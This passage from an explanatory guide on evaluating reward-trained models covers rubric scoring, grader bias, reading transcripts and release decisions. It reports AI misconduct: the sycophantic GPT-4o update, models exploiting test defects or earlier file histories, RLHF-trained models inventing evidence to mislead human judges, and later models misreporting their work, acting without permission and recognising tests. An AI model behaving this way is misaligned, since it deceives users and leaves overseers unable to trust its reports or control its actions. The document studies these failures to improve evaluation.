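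The two graders disagreed about science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, counting ties. Yet at most 1% of the answers it preferred passed its own checks for unnecessary material and repetition, compared with 35% to 42% of the starting model's answers. It seems to have given more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did the opposite. A researcher who wants a survey of a field might likewise prefer the more complete answer, while a student with one narrow question might prefer the shorter one.

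Bansal and colleagues also report that, after they trained their search-query model, two graders who had a reference answer but no rubric rated the final answers higher than before. The reference answer may have made it harder to earn a good rating with padding.

Grouping did worse on ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the research literature. The model trained with the rewritten groups scored 61.1, and the model trained with the weighted sum scored 62.9. The grouped model sometimes left out minor methods that the other model listed.

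### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

Mahmoud et al. and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disagree about what a team should fix. If the problem is that rubrics rarely penalize anything, the team should write more criteria about what to avoid, but if the problem is that scores are simply added up, it can keep its criteria and combine them differently.

One experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* nearly separates the two. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist: the answer should be relevant and suited to the person asking. They also tested this criterion by editing answers. The table shows appropriateness with and without the added criterion.

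| How the criteria combine | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion raised appropriateness by 6 to 8 points, however the criteria were combined. Replacing the sum raised it by 9 to 11 points, with or without the new criterion. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, but even with both changes, the best model scored 10 points below the starting model.

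The comparison is confounded, however. The failure clauses in the rewritten groups are criteria about what to avoid, so that row changes the contents of the rubric as well as the sum. A grader that gives one overall score may also mark an answer down for faults that aren't on the list. And the added criterion is nearly the same as the clinicians' criteria, so training on it prepared the model for the test.

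A better experiment would train two models with the sum and two with word-for-word groups, adding a set of new penalties for one model in each pair. People who had not seen the test criteria would write the penalties, and the team would check before training that the training grader applied them accurately. If missing criteria are the main cause, penalties should restore most of the quality even under the sum. If the sum is the main cause, word-for-word groups should help much more than penalties.

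Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, changed the reward in another way. They kept the weighted sum as a measure of coverage, C, and had a grader work out the share of sentences, P, that were both necessary and correct. With equal weight on each, the reward is

reward = 2 × P × C ÷ (P + C)

In the kettle example, suppose 90% of the sentences in the short reply are necessary and correct, and 30% of those in the long one are. The short reply then scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.72, and the long reply scores 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1.0 = 0.42.

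When graders compared medical answers without a rubric, they preferred the model trained with the ordinary sum to the starting model only 10.6% of the time. The new reward raised this to 68.0%, with similar coverage and much shorter answers. The method worked better than regrouping, but it doesn't settle the dispute because it both penalizes things that the rubric ignored and prevents high coverage from making up for very low precision.

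Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found that how they combined criteria made little difference when they used rubrics to choose the better of two existing answers. With the criteria and verdicts fixed, a flat sum chose correctly 73.2% of the time with one grader and 73.0% with another, compared with 72.6% and 71.3% when they combined the scores through a hierarchy. Nobody had optimised those answers against the rubric, so this finding does not contradict the training results. A team therefore can't choose a scoring method by its accuracy on existing answers alone.

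### Bias in graders without a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel saw no rubric, but they told it to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions match the trained model's faults quite closely. They may be good instructions, but a prompt with less emphasis on length might have produced a smaller majority for the starting model. Ryu and colleagues used the same prompt, though their trained model also beat the starting model under other prompts.

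Graders can also favour long answers. On AlpacaEval, Rezaei and colleagues' entire gain from a human-written rubric disappeared after a correction for length. To limit this bias, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave the same tight length limit to the model trained with the weighted sum and the one trained with the rewritten groups. The rewritten groups won 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science. That supports grouping over the sum, but it doesn't show that grouping improves on the starting model. In medicine, without the tight limit, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the starting model to the grouped one in 33% of decided comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%.

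An evaluation grader may also favor the same kinds of answers as the training grader. The researchers trained the weighted-sum model on rewards from Doubao-mini, then scored its appropriateness with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family, and two graders from other families.

| Grader | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | −8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
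| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | −19.3 |

All three scores fell, but much less with the related grader. A team that used only Doubao-lite might have accepted its 8-point loss because the same grader also measured a 17.7-point rise in coverage. Training seems to have produced more answers that Doubao models credit too easily. The share of clinician criteria that Doubao-lite marked as met and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro could also be too harsh on long answers, and the disagreement alone can't show which grader is wrong.

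Checks against clinicians provide only limited evidence that the graders are reliable. On a large set of answers that physicians graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with them, close to the average physician's 0.65. On the criteria for complex responses, it scored 0.45, compared with the physicians' 0.57. The experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' study checked single criteria in answers from older models. Neither study asked clinicians which model's answers they preferred as a whole, so both reversals depend on language models' grading of what a patient needs.

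### Other tasks, other graders and other criteria

A test can be independent of training in three ways, and each exposes a different fault. New tasks show whether what the policy learned works beyond its training prompts. A different grader catches credit that the training grader gave for things missing from the answer. In *MetaRubric* (2026), for example, training reward rose while new answers met less of the rubric, according to three stronger graders. Different criteria can reveal losses in qualities that the reward leaves out.

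The shop can vary these one at a time, using the same two models throughout. The figures are invented.

| Emails | Grader | Criteria | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training grader | Rubric | 0.55 | 0.85 | +0.30 |
| New | Training grader | Rubric | 0.54 | 0.82 | +0.28 |
| New | Stronger grader | Rubric | 0.52 | 0.70 | +0.18 |
| New | Stronger grader | Held-out criteria | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.04 |

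The gain hardly shrinks on new emails, so memorisation is not the main problem. It falls by 0.10 with the stronger grader, which points to undeserved credit. The last row shows a loss on qualities that the rubric doesn't measure. The shop can't subtract that row from the one above, because points on the two sets of criteria aren't worth the same.

Held-out criteria have to reward different kinds of things from the training criteria, because rewording them isn't enough. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong grader improved on HealthBench, which had new questions, a different grader and criteria from a different source. But when the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, it preferred the starting model on 57% of the prompts where both this comparison and the rubric-based one had a winner. Like the training criteria, most of HealthBench's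 criteria reward an answer for containing something, so a model that had learned to include more could do well on them.

For the same reason, the shop shouldn't create its held-out set by removing a random third of its rubric. Most of the removed criteria would require the reply to mention another detail, so a policy that mentions everything would meet them. Instead, staff who haven't seen the rubric should write a few criteria about the reply as a whole, such as whether a customer who reads only the first two sentences would know what to do.

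## When people reading the outputs disagree with the scores

When a model scores well on everything a team measures but troubles the people who read its outputs, the team has to decide whether to release it. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It relied on the scores and released the update, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

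The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it gave answers that pleased users even when they did not serve them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

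Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.12 towards the flattering reply. The frank reply still leads by 0.18 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.06 after all three. Only testing the combined model for flattery can reveal this.

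OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions with real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Expert testers who knew the Model Spec well also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

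OpenAI launched the update because users had responded positively to it, and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later said that it had been wrong to launch the update and should have paid closer attention to its testers.

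### Where the process failed

The new reward favoured agreement. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Someone who asks whether to quit her job may give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up long before she finds out whether it was good advice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

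OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Writing down a criterion before training does little good if nobody measures whether the model meets it.

A simple test might have been enough to support the testers' unease with numbers. A team could ask each model the same questions twice, with the user leaning towards opposite answers, and count how often the model changes its answer to match. If the old model had switched on 10 questions out of 100 and the new one on 30, the testers would have had evidence that the new model was more likely to agree with users.

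The A/B test could not fill this gap because it measured much the same approval as the reward. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because OpenAI had trained the model on users' ratings, it could expect approval to rise whether or not the advice got better. The test used new conversations and real people, but it still shared the reward's bias towards agreement. A related model grader can share that bias too.

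### What reading reveals about a score

Readers can also discover that a gain came from the test. Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, once compared two models on a data analysis test, and the newer one scored nine points higher. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk he gave, says he was about to send the result to Anthropic's researchers as evidence of a real advance, but first he opened the transcripts, the full records of what each model had written and done.

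The newer model tended to cap the number of rows its database queries returned by adding a LIMIT clause. This is often sensible, but here it happened to avoid a defect in the test software. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the nine-point gain disappeared. The repair confirmed the explanation that reading the transcripts had suggested. Without such a check, a reader may accept a plausible explanation that is wrong.

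Anthropic advises against taking any evaluation score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some of the transcripts. Its guide describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at file histories from earlier attempts. It also describes tasks in METR's benchmark in which models were told to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than those that ignored it.

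Some causes of a false gain do not show up in an answer. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. A reader who saw only the final answers might attribute that difference to the model. Transcripts can help if they record that a program ran out of memory or time.

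Reading is slow, and Anthropic notes that reviewers get tired, cover the material unevenly and usually end up with impressions instead of measurements. A team can reduce these problems by deciding in advance what people will read and how they will record their verdicts.

### A procedure for reading outputs

The shop's staff could compare replies from the starting model and the trained model to the same customer emails. The shop needs two sets of emails, chosen at random from those it kept out of training. For the first set, each model writes one reply per email, as it would for a customer. These pairs show how the models differ in ordinary use.

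For the second set, each model writes eight replies to each email, and the shop keeps the one with the highest reward. These pairs show which kinds of reply earn a high reward, and so how further training is likely to change the model. The shop chooses within each email because the highest-scoring replies overall may be answers to the easiest emails.

Someone who will not be judging the replies removes the models' names and shuffles the order within each pair. The readers see the customer's order and the shop's terms, but not the rubric or the rewards. For each pair, they record which reply they would send and why, and note any reply that nobody should send. They learn which model wrote each reply only after recording all their verdicts.

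Suppose the shop uses 40 emails in each set and gets these invented results.

| Replies compared | Prefer starting model | Prefer trained model | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reply from each model | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Highest-reward reply from each model | 25 | 9 | 6 |

The first row is consistent with no difference between the models, because chance alone often produces a 20–14 split. A 25–9 split is much less likely to be chance. The trained model's ordinary replies may be no worse than before, but its highest-reward replies are worse, so the shop has good reason not to continue training on this reward. It should read the explanations for those 25 verdicts first.

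Blinding works only if readers can't recognise the models. If the trained model writes replies three times as long, the staff will soon guess which is which. The shop can ask them to guess which model wrote each reply and check how often they are right. If they are nearly always right, their expectations may have influenced their verdicts, and the shop could bring in readers who know nothing about the training run.

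Forty replies are also too few to find rare faults. A fault that affects one reply in 20 has an 87% chance of appearing at least once among 40 replies, but a fault that affects one in 100 has only a 33% chance. Once readers notice a fault, a program or a model can search thousands of replies for it, and a person can check the matches.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Readers may also prefer the worse reply. Like a faulty answer-checking program, people approve some wrong answers, and training can raise their approval just by increasing the share of wrong answers they approve. If they come to approve wrong answers as often as right ones, their approval no longer helps identify the right answers.

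A policy can learn to mislead people even if they never grade its outputs during training. A reward model that learns from people's judgments may also learn their weaknesses, such as trusting a confident argument. A policy that learns to exploit these weaknesses in the reward model may then be able to mislead people too.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are now long out of date. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

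The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general one based on chatbot users' preferences. For programming, they had noticed that people mostly checked code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students with programming experience, to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers could see the story and had three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew which model had produced an output, and both earned more money for correct verdicts.

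| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward model, people judged the answers less accurately than chance.

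The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so neither group had become careless. When the trained question-answering model was wrong, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so people relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. Blinding kept people from favouring a model they recognised, but persuasive wrong answers could still mislead them.

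### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the question-answering model had almost no chance to learn to answer correctly. The code cut the stories so short during training that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never received the stories, so they could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded.

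After fixing these problems, they repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer language model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they reintroduced the missing-information problems but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the choice of model also affected the result.

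In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged dense programs that people found hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model.

In the original experiment, people did approve more of the trained models' wrong answers, but Chandna and colleagues' criticism means that the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. The repeat did not include people, and its improved model was still wrong on 28% of questions. Nobody has measured whether those wrong answers were more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on user feedback.

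Both studies suggest that approval is least reliable when the people or models giving it can't check the answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that a model trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. A customer with a broken kettle may give a polite refusal a thumbs-up because she doesn't know that the 30-day limit doesn't apply to her. The shop's staff can look up the terms, so their verdict on whether the reply is correct should count for more than hers, though she is still a better judge of whether she understood it.

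### Behaviour as a reason not to release a model

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process and planned to let some users try updates early and comment on them.

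In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

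Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness". A reward for finishing tasks could make a model both less likely to give up and more likely to exceed its scope, because admitting failure and asking permission both get in the way of finishing. This is only a possible explanation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

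The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a more capable model because of its behaviour, but not that it would do so on testers' impressions alone. In 2026 the model did badly on tests the company had for the behaviour in question, whereas in 2025 the testers had only a vague concern and no measurement to support it.

A decline in behaviour does not always block a release. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's safety report, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

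OpenAI now combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for misbehaviour, according to a December post summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). Fixed tests allow comparisons between models but cover only known problems. The agents can find new problems but can't show how common they are in practice. In November, four outside organisations began assessing the company's models and safeguards from the inside, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Outsiders have less reason than OpenAI's staff to interpret an ambiguous result as support for a launch.

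### Deciding which verdict to trust

When readers' judgments and the scores disagree, a team can look for evidence that neither was based on. The shop could collect the emails for which its staff preferred one reply and the rubric scored another higher. It could then send a randomly chosen half of the customers the reply staff preferred, send the rest the higher-scoring reply, and count how many problems each set of replies resolved. Before sending any, it would have to remove replies that could do harm. Asking more senior staff to settle the disagreements would be quicker, but they may share the first readers' tastes.

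The shop can also test whether training has made mistakes harder for its staff to spot. It takes correct replies from the starting model and the trained model, inserts the same kinds of mistake into some of each, and mixes them with unaltered replies. Suppose staff catch 80% of the mistakes in the starting model's replies but only 50% in the trained model's, without rejecting more of the correct ones. Their approval should then carry less weight for the trained model's replies than for the starting model's. If extra time or access to order records brings the catch rate back up, the shop should change how staff review replies before it stops relying on their judgment.

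The same applies to a rubric. If readers object to something the rubric doesn't measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did, a high score isn't evidence against the objection. If they dispute a fact that the rubric's grader checked against the shop's terms, the readers may be wrong, and someone can check the terms to find out.

A vague sense that something is off is harder to weigh. The GPT-4o testers were right, but in its account, OpenAI does not say how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 9 faulty and 27 sound ones, so their unease would be justified one time in four.

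At that rate, a laboratory that cancelled every update its testers disliked would lose three good updates for every bad one it stopped. Delaying the launch long enough to work out what bothers the testers and test for it would be much less wasteful. The real rate is unknown, but a laboratory could estimate it by recording its testers' concerns before each launch and checking later which proved right.
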